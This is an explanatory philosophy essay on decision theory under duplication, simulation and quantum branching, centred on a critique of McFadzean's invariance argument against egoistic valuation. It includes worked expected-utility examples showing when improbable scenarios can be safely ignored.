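# May a rational agent ignore unlikely duplication, simulation and branching scenarios?

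## Copies, simulations and branching worlds as problems for a decision-maker

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Its usual examples assume a single agent that knows who and where it is and has only one future. Since the late 1970s, philosophers have studied cases in which at least one of these assumptions fails. An agent might have an exact copy, live inside a computer simulation, or divide into several successors. As far as anyone can tell, these things do not happen in ordinary life, and the question is whether a rational agent may ignore them for that reason.

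Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Someone she trusts tells her there is a one in a thousand chance that an exact copy of her exists, with the same memories and thoughts, standing at an identical door and making the same decision. Nothing she can see or remember would be different if this were true. Should the news affect what she does?

Her credence in a claim is her confidence that it is true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Say her credence in rain is 0.3 and her credence in the copy is now 0.001. A credence can be reasonable and still favour a false claim. The philosopher Adam Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, mentions someone who thinks the Yankees probably won the 1955 World Series, when in fact the Dodgers beat them.

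The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The walk is worth 10 points if she stays dry with her hands free, 8 if she carries the umbrella, whatever the weather, and 0 if she gets soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she should take it. Expected utility theory is the view that one ought to choose the act with the highest expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is about fitting means to ends.

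If the copy's walk is just like hers, the possibility of a copy doesn't change her decision, because taking the umbrella is better for both of them. But suppose that, if there is a copy, taking the umbrella would be worse than leaving it by *d* points. The expected advantage of taking it is then 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × *d*, which disappears only when *d* reaches 999. Ordinary decisions about umbrellas don't involve losses that large, though it is easy to invent a scenario that does.

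An agent's best model is the probability distribution over ways the world might be that the agent would defend on its evidence. The walker bases her 0.3 on a weather forecast and her 0.001 on what an informant told her. Her model is best only by her own judgment, and it may well be wrong. But if she would defend the 0.001 when asked, the copy is in her best model, however little she thinks about it.

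### Duplication and self-location

Duplication occurs when two or more agents are in the same subjective state, so that none of them can tell which one it is. In Elga's example, Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon and about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false messages.

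He is therefore certain that there is one villain on the moon and one duplicate in a laboratory, but he cannot work out which of them he is. His memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind do not help, because Dup has the same memories, although Dup's are misleading. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, but admits that he is not entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

A similar predicament can arise without any copying. Elga borrows the case of O'Leary from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary spends a night in the locked trunk of his car, knowing that he will wake at one o'clock, forget having woken, and wake again at two. When he wakes at one, he cannot tell whether it is one or two o'clock.

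Dr. Evil and O'Leary both lack a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) includes an example that the philosopher John Perry published in 1977. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library, where he finds a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. Even if he reads until he knows everything about the building and everything about Lingens, he may still not know that he is Lingens, or that he is standing in aisle five on floor six.

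People's beliefs about where they are, or what time it is, affect what they do. In another of Perry's cases, a professor correctly believes that the department meeting starts at noon. At noon he stays sitting in his office until he realises that the meeting starts *now*. He then gets up, although his belief that it starts at noon has not changed.

Most people who work on beliefs of this kind represent them as David Lewis proposed in 1979, replacing possible worlds with what philosophers now call centred worlds. A centred world is a complete description of a world with one individual and one time in it marked, written as a triple (*w*, *i*, *t*). Elga describes a possible world as a maximally specific way for the world to be, and a centred world as a maximally specific predicament for someone to be in. Dr. Evil is unsure which of two centred worlds he is in, (*w*, Dr. Evil, *t*) or (*w*, Dup,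 *t*), which differ only in the individual. The walker with the umbrella has three to consider. The first is in a world without a copy, and it gets 0.999 of her credence. The other two are in a single world with a copy, where she is either the original or the copy, and she has to divide the remaining 0.001 between them. Elga argues for equal shares, or 0.0005 each.

Lewis thought that decision theory would need very little change to accommodate all this. An agent assigns probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of ordinary ones, and calculates as before. That is roughly right for a single choice at a single moment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that problems arise as time passes. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, an agent who becomes certain of a claim stays certain of it forever. But the professor who is certain at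 half past eleven that it is not yet noon must lose that certainty within half an hour, without having made a mistake at either time. Philosophers now broadly agree that the rule needs amending, but they have not agreed on how to amend it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever raised a more radical doubt in 2013 when they denied that self-locating beliefs explain anyone's actions. When a man's trousers catch fire, he drops to the ground and rolls while his friend stays standing. Cappelen and Dever attribute this to a difference in ability, since both want the man to roll but only he can directly bring it about. Even if this explains the fire case, it helps less with Dr. Evil, who can surrender whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup. He does not know what surrendering would bring him, because it would save him from torture if he is Dup but would only make him lose his plan if he is Dr. Evil.

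### Simulated agents and agents with several successors

In a simulation scenario, someone else's machine is computing the agent and its surroundings. In the best-known discussion, *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that a mind does not have to run on a brain. On that assumption, a computer that reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would have experiences too. It would need to compute only enough of the universe to keep the people inside from noticing anything odd. The simulators could compute distant stars roughly and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looked through a microscope. If somebody did notice an anomaly, the simulators could edit that person's brain state, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

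In this picture, the simulators matter most to a decision-maker, because they can monitor everything in the simulated world and interfere with it in ways that break its physical laws. Bostrom suggests that they might reward or punish the people inside for their conduct, or might switch the simulation off. If so, the result of an act depends partly on the wishes of someone the agent cannot observe. An agent could be in this position without being a copy of anyone. A simulated person may lead a life unlike anyone else's and be ignorant only of the fact that it is taking place in a machine.

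In branching, one agent has several successors. The main example comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum experiment occurs, each in its own world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026), the physicist Lev Vaidman illustrates this with himself. The Lev of 2026 shares memories with exactly one Lev of 2020. In 2030, many Levs will share memories with him, and Vaidman holds that it is meaningless to ask which of them he will be, since he will correspond to them all.

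Suppose Vaidman is about to perform an experiment for which ordinary quantum mechanics gives outcome A a probability of 1/3 and outcome B a probability of 2/3. On his view, he has nothing relevant to be ignorant of beforehand, because the quantum state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time, and both outcomes will occur. He can be ignorant only afterwards. In a 1998 thought experiment of Vaidman's, the experimenter takes a sleeping pill and, while asleep, is moved to room A or room B depending on the result. When he wakes, before he opens his eyes, there is a fact about which room he is in that he does not know. This puts him in much the same position as Lingens in the library.

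Some philosophers of physics think that an observer has something to be uncertain about even before the experiment. Simon Saunders proposed in 2010 that the worlds are distinct all along and are alike until the outcomes differ, and Alastair Wilson has developed the idea further. Each observer would then live in just one world and could sensibly ask which one. That would make branching much more like duplication. Vaidman objects that nothing in the mathematics of standard quantum mechanics corresponds to such worlds, and Saunders has since developed an account of probability that does not rely on them.

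If Vaidman is right, the scenarios pose different problems at the moment of choice. A duplicated agent can know everything about the world and still not know who it is. An agent about to branch can know who it is, but it has several futures to provide for. A simulated agent may have no double and only one future, but others control its surroundings. Actual examples usually combine these problems. The Philosophy Defense Force controls Dup's surroundings, much as simulators would. Elga also retells a story by the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting some brains in vats notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of those brains are in a state he could not tell from his own, he faces both duplication and something very like simulation.

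Field's story also shows why "unlikely" needs care. The hypothesis that nothing exists except one deluded brain conflicts with most of what anybody believes, and Elga accepts that a person can reasonably give it very little credence, even without evidence that rules it out. The maintenance man's worry conflicts with nothing he believes about the world, since he already accepts that the vats and their contents exist. On Elga's view, he is not entitled to the same bias against it. The walker's 0.001 reflects her doubt that there is a copy at all. If she became sure that there was one, her earlier doubt would give her no reason to think that she was the original.

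David McFadzean set out the disagreement over such cases briefly in two notes written in 2025 with the language model ChatGPT 5.2. *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism* (2025) lists copies, simulations and successors as possible instantiations of one agent. *Against the Recovery of Egoism* (2025) discusses whether an agent that cares about what happens to "me" may disregard situations in which "me" refers to more than one thing. A defender of egoism can say that these situations are rare exceptions that practical reasoning may ignore. McFadzean replies that an agent optimising under uncertainty may not ignore anything to which its best model gives a probability above zero.

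## The argument that an agent's values must cover every scenario it thinks possible

McFadzean reaches this reply in two steps. He first argues that an agent with an indistinguishable double cannot coherently care about itself as such. He then extends this conclusion to an agent that merely thinks such a double is possible. The steps appear in separate papers, both dated 15 December 2025, numbered I.3 and I.3.1 in Axionic Agency, a series on AI alignment. *Axionic Papers*, a public set of study notes on the series, describes its notes as interpretations and refers readers to the Axionic Agency Lab for the authoritative text.

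McFadzean objects to indexical valuation, which means valuing outcomes by what happens to "me" rather than by a description anyone could use. Indexicals are words, such as "me" and "my", whose reference depends on who is using them. Rational egoism relies on them, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the claim that I ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. McFadzean does not object to an agent that wants to stay alive in order to finish a cathedral, because it values the cathedral. Nor does he say that egoists are wicked, or that everyone's welfare counts equally. *From Parfit to Invariance*, which introduces the two papers, gives a machine that cares only about paperclips as an example of an agent whose values meet the argument's requirement.

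In *Discrediting Egoism*, Sanford (2021) reports that people have regarded a decisive argument against egoism as the Holy Grail of moral philosophy, and thinks it quixotic to keep looking for one. McFadzean's argument would be decisive against egoism if it worked.

### Two instances and one survivor

Suppose an agent's model of the world contains two instances of the agent, A1 and A2, and nothing in the model favours either one as the referent of "I". The agent values a history *h* by the rule V(*h*) = 1 if I survive, and 0 otherwise. In the history it is considering, only A1 survives.

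To work out V(*h*), the agent has to decide which instance "I" stands for. The history is worth 1 if "I" stands for A1 and 0 if it stands for A2. Both labellings are equally accurate and predict the same events, so the value changes even though no physical fact does. McFadzean concludes that "I" does not pick out anything in the world for the agent to value.

The general version needs two definitions. A relabelling, written π, exchanges the names of entities in the model. It is model-preserving if the new model is isomorphic to the old one, meaning that it has the same structure under different names, and makes the same predictions about everything observable that one can state without indexicals. A valuation V is then representation-invariant if

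V(*h*) = V(π·*h*)

for every history *h* and every model-preserving π, where π·*h* is the history after relabelling. If even one such relabelling changes the value of one history, V is "essentially indexical".

McFadzean postulates the demand for invariance rather than deriving it from anything more basic. The postulate is that when two descriptions differ only by a model-preserving relabelling and make identical predictions, a reflectively coherent agent must not value them differently solely because of the relabelling. Roughly, an agent is reflectively coherent if its values still make sense to it after it has examined them and its own model of itself.

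The theorem concerns a model in which two entities, *a* and *b*, share every non-indexical property and swapping them is model-preserving. If "I" refers to *a*, any valuation that privileges the referent of "I" is then essentially indexical. To prove this, let π swap *a* and *b*, and take a history *h* in which *a* meets the privileged condition (survival, say) and *b* does not. In π·*h*, *b* survives and *a* does not. The egoist's valuation V privileges *a* in both histories, so it gives *h* a higher value than π·*h*. Hence V(*h*) ≠ V(π·*h*), although both histories describe the same physical world.

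McFadzean compares this to physics, where a law must not depend on where the physicist puts the origin of the coordinates. He thinks an agent that has noticed the problem can stick to one labelling without a reason, choose between labellings at random, or rewrite its values so that "I" no longer appears in them. In his view, only rewriting its values makes the agent more coherent.

### The reply to an egoist who calls such cases rare

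Most people have no double, so an egoist might accept the theorem and keep acting as before. The second paper discusses this response along with five others. In most of them, the egoist names a property, says that exactly one entity has it, cares only about that entity, and treats any exceptions to this uniqueness as negligible.

The property might be causal continuity, so that "I" am whoever the present chain of thought leads to. McFadzean answers that if an agent A divides into B and C, the chain leads to both, so continuity gives no reason to favour B. The property might instead be priority, so that only the original counts. He replies that in a world of simulations and resets, two histories can make all the same predictions but differ on which instance came first. An egoist who cares only about instances made of a certain material faces the same problem if there are two of them. In McFadzean's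 view, one who gives more weight to instances that run longer, or on more hardware, is no longer an egoist, because the weights, rather than the idea of "me", now determine how much each instance counts.

The remaining move is the appeal to rarity. Set out in full, with the theorem supplying the fourth line, McFadzean's reply that "valuation must be robust" to such cases runs as follows:

1. A reflectively coherent agent optimises under uncertainty.
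2. A symmetry that has a probability above zero under the agent's best model is part of that uncertainty.
3. So the agent's valuation must be robust to that symmetry.
4. Indexical valuation is not robust to it.
5. So a reflectively coherent agent does not value outcomes indexically.

The study notes describe an egoist's dismissal of the symmetry as a "refusal of reflective robustness", which is a charge of incoherence, not negligence. *Axionic Agency — Key Concepts* lists negligence separately, under a condition about harming other agents.

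McFadzean also states a stronger version, in which an agent may not ignore any "reachable" refinement of its model. This would include symmetries to which the agent now assigns zero probability, if it could come to believe in them by improving its model. *Axionic Agency — Interlude III* (2025) gives a more cautious version, in which indexical valuation fails when the agent's model of itself represents branching or symmetry. A person with no double could accept the cautious version without giving up indexical valuation today.

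Line 1 is close to a statement of expected utility theory, and line 2 is hard to deny. The walker with the umbrella included the copy in her best model when she gave it a credence of 0.001. The argument therefore depends on whether the theorem supports line 4 and on what "robust" means in line 3. The word has several meanings, which lead to quite different demands.

### Whether relabelling changes anything an egoist cares about

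An egoist can object, drawing on David Lewis, that V is a function of centred worlds rather than histories. Centred worlds are written here as pairs (*h*, *i*), omitting the time. The egoist's V(*h*, *i*) is 1 if the marked individual *i* survives in *h*, and 0 otherwise. There are four cases.

| | A1 is marked | A2 is marked |
|---|---|---|
| *h*: A1 survives, A2 dies | 1 | 0 |
| π·*h*: A2 survives, A1 dies | 0 | 1 |

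If we now exchange the two names everywhere, including on the mark, the pair (*h*, A1), worth 1, becomes (π·*h*, A2), also worth 1. In general, a complete relabelling never changes how much the egoist values a situation, because a survivor still survives under a new name. That is, V(π·*h*, π(*i*)) = V(*h*, *i*).

McFadzean gets two different values because he changes only part of the description. In the example, he keeps the history and moves the mark from A1 to A2. In the proof, he renames the instances but leaves the mark on the name *a*. Either way, the marked individual lives in one case and dies in the other, so an egoist would naturally value the two cases differently.

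A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, explains how a value like this can be definite by comparing it to a number in a computer's memory that gives a position in one of the computer's files. The number still leads to the same data if someone moves the whole computer, but it leads to something else if someone copies it to another computer with different files. It is still meaningful, because it has a definite referent once one says which computer it is in.

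McFadzean would probably answer that he objects to the mark itself. On his view, nothing in the world corresponds to it, and an agent whose values depend on it has written its own perspective into them. He and the egoist can agree that no function of unmarked histories expresses egoism. But the postulate forbids only differences in value due solely to relabelling, and the centred egoist's values contain none. To reach the theorem's conclusion, McFadzean needs the further premise that an agent must not care which individual it is. That is very nearly the denial of egoism, so an egoist has no reason to grant it.

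The comparison with physics does not establish the premise either. The distance from a thermometer to a fire depends on which thermometer one means, though not on where the physicist puts the origin of the coordinates. An egoist can say that her own welfare is the same kind of quantity, fixed once one specifies whose welfare it is.

It would also be odd to treat indexicals as mere notation, because much action depends on them, as in the case of Perry's professor and the noon meeting. Prosser (2015) argues in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?* that "I", "here" and "now" have an essential role in common kinds of action. McFadzean's framework accommodates this with a "Vantage", the here and now from which an agent acts. According to *Axionic Agency — Key Concepts*, choice is ill-posed without one.

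So in this framework an agent needs an indexical in order to choose, but is not allowed one in its values. This is consistent, since the paperclip machine has to know where it is to reach the wire but need not care about itself. But that does not make it inconsistent for an agent to have an indexical in its values. In metaethics, Ayars and Rosen (2021), in *Noncognitivism and agent-centered norms*, credit James Dreier and Allan Gibbard with describing a coherent state of mind that would count as accepting egoism, on the view that to accept a norm is to have a certain attitude rather than to believe a fact. They add that the two accounts break down when extended to other theories, but this gives no support to the idea that egoists contradict themselves.

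### Whether the history with one survivor is symmetric

The theorem has a second difficulty, unrelated to centred worlds. The theorem applies to entities that share every non-indexical property. Survival is a non-indexical property, and *a* and *b* differ in it, because *a* survives and *b* does not in the history that the proof relies on.

Restricting the model to the time before the death, when the two are still alike, does not save the proof. *h* and π·*h* then describe ways things could continue. If they differ physically, for example in which of two rooms the body is in, they are separate outcomes, and the postulate allows an agent to prefer one. If they do not differ, they are the same outcome, and the centred egoist already values it consistently.

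The argument cannot rest on the word "isomorphic" alone, because every renaming produces an isomorphic model. If we exchange the names of Dr. Evil and the walker with the umbrella and carry all their properties across, the new model has the same structure as the old. If this were enough, the argument would apply to any two people and the copies would be irrelevant. McFadzean sometimes seems happy with that, since he says that location-based egoism fails even without duplication. But he would then have no reply to someone who calls duplication rare, because the rarity would no longer matter. The theorem needs a true symmetry, a swap that leaves everything as it was, and there is none when one of the pair is dead.

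Actual examples of duplication and branching do not meet the condition, because they involve differences that anyone could state without saying "me". Duplication does not meet it even while both parties are alive, since Dr. Evil is on the moon and Dup is in a laboratory. In Vaidman's branching experiment, the successors wake in different rooms, and the branches have weights of 1/3 and 2/3.

McFadzean's best answer, I suspect many readers will feel, is that the symmetry which matters is in the agent's view of itself.

 

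*From Parfit to Invariance* describes several entities as "equally eligible" to be the agent, and as far as Dr. Evil can tell, he and Dup are equally eligible. But then his problem is that he doesn't know which one he is, a problem expected utility theory can already handle. Suppose he gives each possibility a credence of 1/2 and assigns 1 to his surviving and 0 to his not surviving. A history with one survivor is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ to him, whichever of them survives, so his valuation of histories passes the test V(*h*) = V(π·*h*).

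McFadzean would say this is really an aggregation rule, like the rule that weights instances by their hardware. But the halves are credences, which change with evidence. If Dr. Evil learned that he was on the moon, he would value the survival of the man on the moon at 1 and Dup's at 0. An agent that had divided its concern between the two would still care about both. There is a separate dispute about how copies count, and so about whether the credences should be equal.

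### Parfit on division

An agent that is about to divide may know everything relevant and still have two futures, so it cannot appeal to ignorance. Derek Parfit made this case central to the philosophy of personal identity. In *Personal identity* (1971), he argued that identity over time is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and that in its nature it is a matter of degree. In his example My Division, surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character.

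The outcome seems to allow four descriptions: he does not survive, he survives as the first person, he survives as the second, or he survives as both. Choosing one of the two people would be arbitrary. It is hard to believe that he has died, because he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and the success of the other can hardly change that. Parfit (1993) later put the core of his argument in two premises: identity is a one-one relation, so one person cannot be identical with two different people, and what matters in survival need not be one-one. It follows that what matters in survival is not identity.

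Parfit's candidate is relation R, which *What Matters in Survival* defines as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct memories, lasting intentions and character traits, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of connectedness. A person can stand in relation R to two successors at once.

The view has uncomfortable consequences. Moore and Gottlieb's *Can you be selfish without a self?* describes Parfit's Branch Line case, in which a transporter builds a healthy replica on Mars but leaves the original with a damaged body and a few days to live. Most people would regard the original's situation as almost as bad as ordinary death. Parfit disagrees, and holds that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

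How this affects egoism depends on which of two conclusions one draws. On the Moderate View, as Moore and Gottlieb explain it, relation R justifies special concern for one's future selves, though perhaps less as the connections weaken over the years. On the Extreme View, nothing justifies that concern. *From Parfit to Invariance* credits Parfit with decisively undermining naive egoism but objects that he left room for a privileged concern for oneself. McFadzean wants to rule out that concern by asking which references may anchor value.

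The gap is harder to close than McFadzean suggests. Before the operation there is only one patient, so "me" refers to him unambiguously. He can care about everybody who will stand in relation R to his present self, which includes both successors and excludes strangers. He does not have to favour B over C, so McFadzean's point that continuity does not single out B is no objection to his view. McFadzean says that an agent who distributes value across instances has already given up egoism. If so, the patient has given up only the belief that exactly one future person is him. He still cares about his successors because of their relation to him, and he may still be thoroughly selfish towards everyone else.

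Some philosophers would not concede even that much. Lewis held that two people share the patient's body before the operation, and that identity can therefore still be what matters. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, replied that it cannot. Jacob Ross argues that nobody can accommodate division without rejecting basic intuitions of everyday ethical thinking, even by denying that the patient ceases to exist. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, answers that Ross has not shown this for Lewis's view.

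### From the strange cases to the ordinary ones

Even if egoism breaks down when there are two of "me", it is a further claim that it has already broken down for a person with no double. In *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb raise this doubt as a reply to Parfit, asking why a theory isn't good enough if it guides people's choices across realistic life events, especially if the thought experiments might be impossible.

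If the cases really were impossible, McFadzean's condition of nonzero probability would not apply to them. But an agent who says only that they might be impossible will usually still have some credence that they are possible. McFadzean then has a good argument from the arithmetic of expected utility. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 0.999 × 8 + 0.001 × *u*, where *u* is the value of what happens if there is a copy. If *u* is a small number, the second term hardly affects the sum, but if *u* is undefined because "what happens to me" has no meaning there, the whole sum is undefined, and making the probability a thousand times smaller would not change that.

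This is the best case for the strict demand, but the demand it supports is modest. The egoist needs a number for *u* only where the copies fare differently, since otherwise it makes no difference which of them is "me". Even then, often any number will do. If every outcome in the walker's example lies between 0 and 10 points, the world with the copy can count against the umbrella by at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points. The world without the copy favors the umbrella by 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 points. Taking the umbrella is therefore better by at least 0.989 points whatever rule she adopts, so she can decide without choosing a rule.

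A will that leaves the house "to my surviving child" has a similar gap. It doesn't settle who inherits the house if two children survive, and a careful lawyer would add a clause for that case, but the will works as written if only one child survives.

McFadzean might reply that the egoist concedes the point by adding the clause. Suppose she decides to value the average welfare of everyone who fits a certain full description, which in ordinary life only she fits. This rule applies whether one person fits the description or two, and it no longer contains the word "me". The reply seems right, but it shows only that the form of her values would change, since in ordinary life she would behave just as selfishly as before.

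### Wei Dai's egoist who is about to be copied

Her new rule is one of three designs for a selfish agent that Wei Dai considers in *Where do selfish values come from?*. The first agent values its own perceptions, like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning machine. The second has fixed values that refer to states of the world and include a detailed description of itself. The third starts by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one.

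Dai finds that the first and third designs are not reflectively consistent, because by their own standards they would do better to be built differently. His test is the counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands one way, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent is the kind that would have paid when asked. Before the toss, an agent would want to be that kind, but an agent of the first or third design refuses to pay once the coin has landed badly. The second design avoids this problem, but people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

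A comment under the post describes a simpler case. An egoist is about to be copied, and afterwards one of the two will have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Beforehand, if she gives herself an even chance of being either, the first option is worth ½ × 1 = ½ to her and the second ½ × 2 = 1, so she hopes the chooser will pick the second. But a chooser who is still an egoist will compare 1 with 0 and pick the first. The original egoist therefore has a reason to become another kind of agent before she is copied.

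This is a better argument against indexical values than the theorem, because it does not rely on a postulate that the egoist could reject. The result is bad by her own preferences. However, the argument does not show that she contradicts herself at any one moment, since each choice is clear when she makes it. She is in much the same position as people who lock up their cigarettes to keep themselves from smoking later.

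This argument also lets us calculate what she gains by binding herself. If she is certain to be copied, she gains 1 − ½ = ½ a unit. If the probability is 0.001, she gains 0.0005 units, and she should leave her values alone if changing them would lose her more than that. Her obligation to change therefore shrinks with the probability, whereas on McFadzean's argument any probability above zero obliges her to change.

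The change would not necessarily make her unselfish, either. Dai thinks that an artificial agent of the third design would freeze its current values and become an agent of the second design. A human might instead decide that letting observations change her values had been a mistake, and go back to the values she had before her first observation, which would not be selfish at all. Dai does not know which response is right, or whether people should keep the inconsistent values they have.

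If premise 3 requires values that no relabelling could disturb, an egoist can reject it, for the reasons above. A weaker premise is much harder to reject. It requires an agent's values to settle any choice the agent may face according to its best model, wherever the answer could affect what it does now. Under this premise, Dr. Evil must decide what "me" means as soon as he reads the message, and so must anyone with an appointment to be copied. The walker can put off the question because she can calculate that the answer would not affect her decision about the umbrella, not because the scenario is strange.

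McFadzean could not excuse any agent from covering these scenarios on the grounds that they are rare. According to the *Axionic Agency FAQ*, all the framework's claims are conditional on the many-worlds interpretation, among other assumptions. An agent that accepts that interpretation expects to have many successors by tomorrow, so it needs values that apply to more than one of them, even if those values recommend what it would have done anyway.

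## What it means for a decision to be robust when the model may be wrong

The weaker version of McFadzean's premise requires only that an agent's values be defined wherever they could affect a choice, a requirement we can call "coverage". Coverage doesn't determine which act the agent should choose. An agent with values for every scenario might weigh each scenario by its probability, as expected utility theory requires, insist on an act that turns out tolerably in every scenario, however improbable, or look for an act that would still rank first if the agent's probabilities were somewhat different. People call decisions "robust" for meeting any of these demands, but an argument for one demand often doesn't support another.

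Suppose an agent must choose between two acts. Act A is worth 10 points if the world is as it seems and −100 in some strange scenario, such as one where a copy of the agent is harmed by the choice. Act B is worth 8 points in the ordinary scenario and 0 in the strange one. All four outcomes have a value, so the agent's values cover both scenarios whichever act it picks.

If the strange scenario has a probability of 0.01, the expected utility of A is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and that of B is 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. An agent that weighs scenarios by their probability therefore chooses A. An agent that wants a tolerable result in every scenario, and can tolerate 0 but not −100, chooses B.

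Whether A remains the better act depends on how far the true probability could be from 0.01. The two acts tie when 2(1 − *p*) = 100*p*, which gives *p* = 2/102, or about 0.0196. A is still better if the true probability is 0.015, but not if it is 0.02.

| Probability of the strange scenario | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.89 | 7.99 |
| 0.01 | 8.90 | 7.92 |
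| 0.0196 | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| 0.05 | 4.50 | 7.60 |

With an estimated probability of 0.0001, A would remain preferable even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 100, but its worst outcome would still be −100. A stable choice can therefore be disastrous in the worst case. A ranking can also be stable without full coverage, as in the walker's decision about the umbrella.

McFadzean's best argument, that one undefined term leaves the whole sum undefined, supports coverage but gives the agent no reason to prefer B. An agent can give the strange scenario a probability of 0.01, include the −100 in its calculation and still choose A without ignoring anything.

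### When leaving a scenario out changes nothing

Most people leave such scenarios out of the calculation altogether, and a little algebra shows when this does no harm. Suppose A beats B by *D* points if the strange scenario is false and loses to B by *L* points if it is true. With *p* as the scenario's probability, A has the higher expected utility when

(1 − *p*)*D* > *pL*, or equivalently *L* < *D*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

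Someone who leaves the scenario out looks only at *D* and chooses A. Including the scenario leads to the same choice as long as *L* is below the limit on the right. If *p* is 0.001 and *D* is 10, the limit is 10 × 999 = 9,990 points.

In the example with a probability of 0.01, *D* is 2 and the limit is 2 × 99 = 198. A loses by 100 in the strange scenario, which is within the limit, so leaving the scenario out is harmless. At a probability of 0.05, the limit falls to 2 × 19 = 38. The loss of 100 now exceeds it, and leaving the scenario out lowers the agent's expected score by 7.6 − 4.5 = 3.1 points. If the agent knows only a range for the probability, it should run the test with the highest value in that range.

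Whether the test allows an agent to ignore a scenario depends on the decision as well as the scenario. The same copy may be irrelevant to a walker who has a strong reason to take her umbrella but relevant to one who is almost indifferent, since a *D* of 0.01 lowers the limit to 9.99 points when *p* is 0.001. A mistake would do the almost indifferent walker little harm, though, because the expected loss from ignoring a scenario is never more than *pL*, which here is about a hundredth of a point. If the strange scenario also favours A, ignoring it is harmless at any probability.

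The agent has to test all the scenarios it plans to ignore as a group. Suppose there are a hundred separate scenarios, each with a probability of 0.001, and A loses to B by 100 points in every one. Each scenario passes the test easily on its own, because the 100-point loss is far below the limit of 2 × 999 = 1,998 points. But together the scenarios have a probability of 0.1, so A's expected gain is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points and its expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points. An agent that dismissed the scenarios one by one would wrongly choose A.

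### Regularity, and how much has a probability above zero

McFadzean's condition covers any symmetry with a probability above zero and does not mention *L*. How much it covers therefore depends on what gets a probability of exactly zero. According to the principle of regularity, hardly anything should. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) states this principle as the norm that a rational agent gives a claim a credence of 0 only if the claim is true in none of the possibilities the agent recognises.

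Regularity is the rule that a rational agent should not give any possibility zero probability, but philosophers disagree about which kind of possibility it should cover. *Regularity Reformulated*, by Tang, attributes a version based on logical possibility to Abner Shimony, one based on metaphysical possibility to David Lewis and one based on what the agent knows to Robert Stalnaker. Tang argues that the logical and metaphysical versions are too strict, since they would make it irrational for a person to be certain of her own existence. Versions based on what the agent knows or believes are too lax in other cases. Someone who believes that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE could be completely certain of it without breaking the rule.

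Under the lax versions, an agent could easily escape McFadzean's condition by believing it had no copy. It could then give copies a credence of 0, and the argument would not apply to it. McFadzean therefore needs something closer to Shimony's version, or the "reachable" refinements of the stronger argument.

Tang lists three common reasons for accepting regularity. First, evidence for a claim that could be false is never incontrovertible, so it cannot justify total certainty. Second, an agent with a credence of 0 in such a claim will accept a bet on which it might lose something and cannot win anything. Third, the agent seems closed-minded, because the standard rule for learning from evidence can never raise a credence of 0.

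Easwaran answers the charge of closed-mindedness by treating conditional credences as basic. An agent that learns something to which it had given a credence of 0 can then become confident of other things to which it had given 0. Under the rule, a credence of 0 stays at 0 if one instead defines the credence in X given Y as the credence in both divided by the credence in Y.

For some claims, any ordinary positive probability also looks too high. If someone throws an infinitely fine dart at random, it has to land on some point of the board, but there are too many points for each to have the same positive real probability. Lewis and Brian Skyrms suggested giving each point an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Easwaran thinks these numbers have far more structure than anyone's credences do. If they are legitimate, a scenario could meet McFadzean's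 condition by having a probability above zero and still never change a choice with finite stakes, because the limit *D*(1 − *p*)/*p* is larger than any finite number when *p* is infinitesimal.

Under a strict form of regularity, copies and simulations get positive probability because neither contradicts logic. The same is true of a simulation whose owners torture everyone who carries an umbrella, and of one whose owners torture everyone who leaves it at home. Whatever the walker does, it leads to the worst outcome she can describe in at least one scenario. If she demands a tolerable result in every scenario with positive probability, she has no acceptable act. If she only looks for the act with the best worst case, all her acts tie.

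An agent that weighs scenarios by their probability does not get stuck this way. The walker has no more reason to expect simulators who hate umbrellas than simulators who hate their absence, so the two possibilities roughly cancel. Premise 3 therefore cannot be defended if "robust" means tolerable in every possible case. Anyone who wants protection against bad cases must first say which cases, or which probabilities, are worth protecting against.

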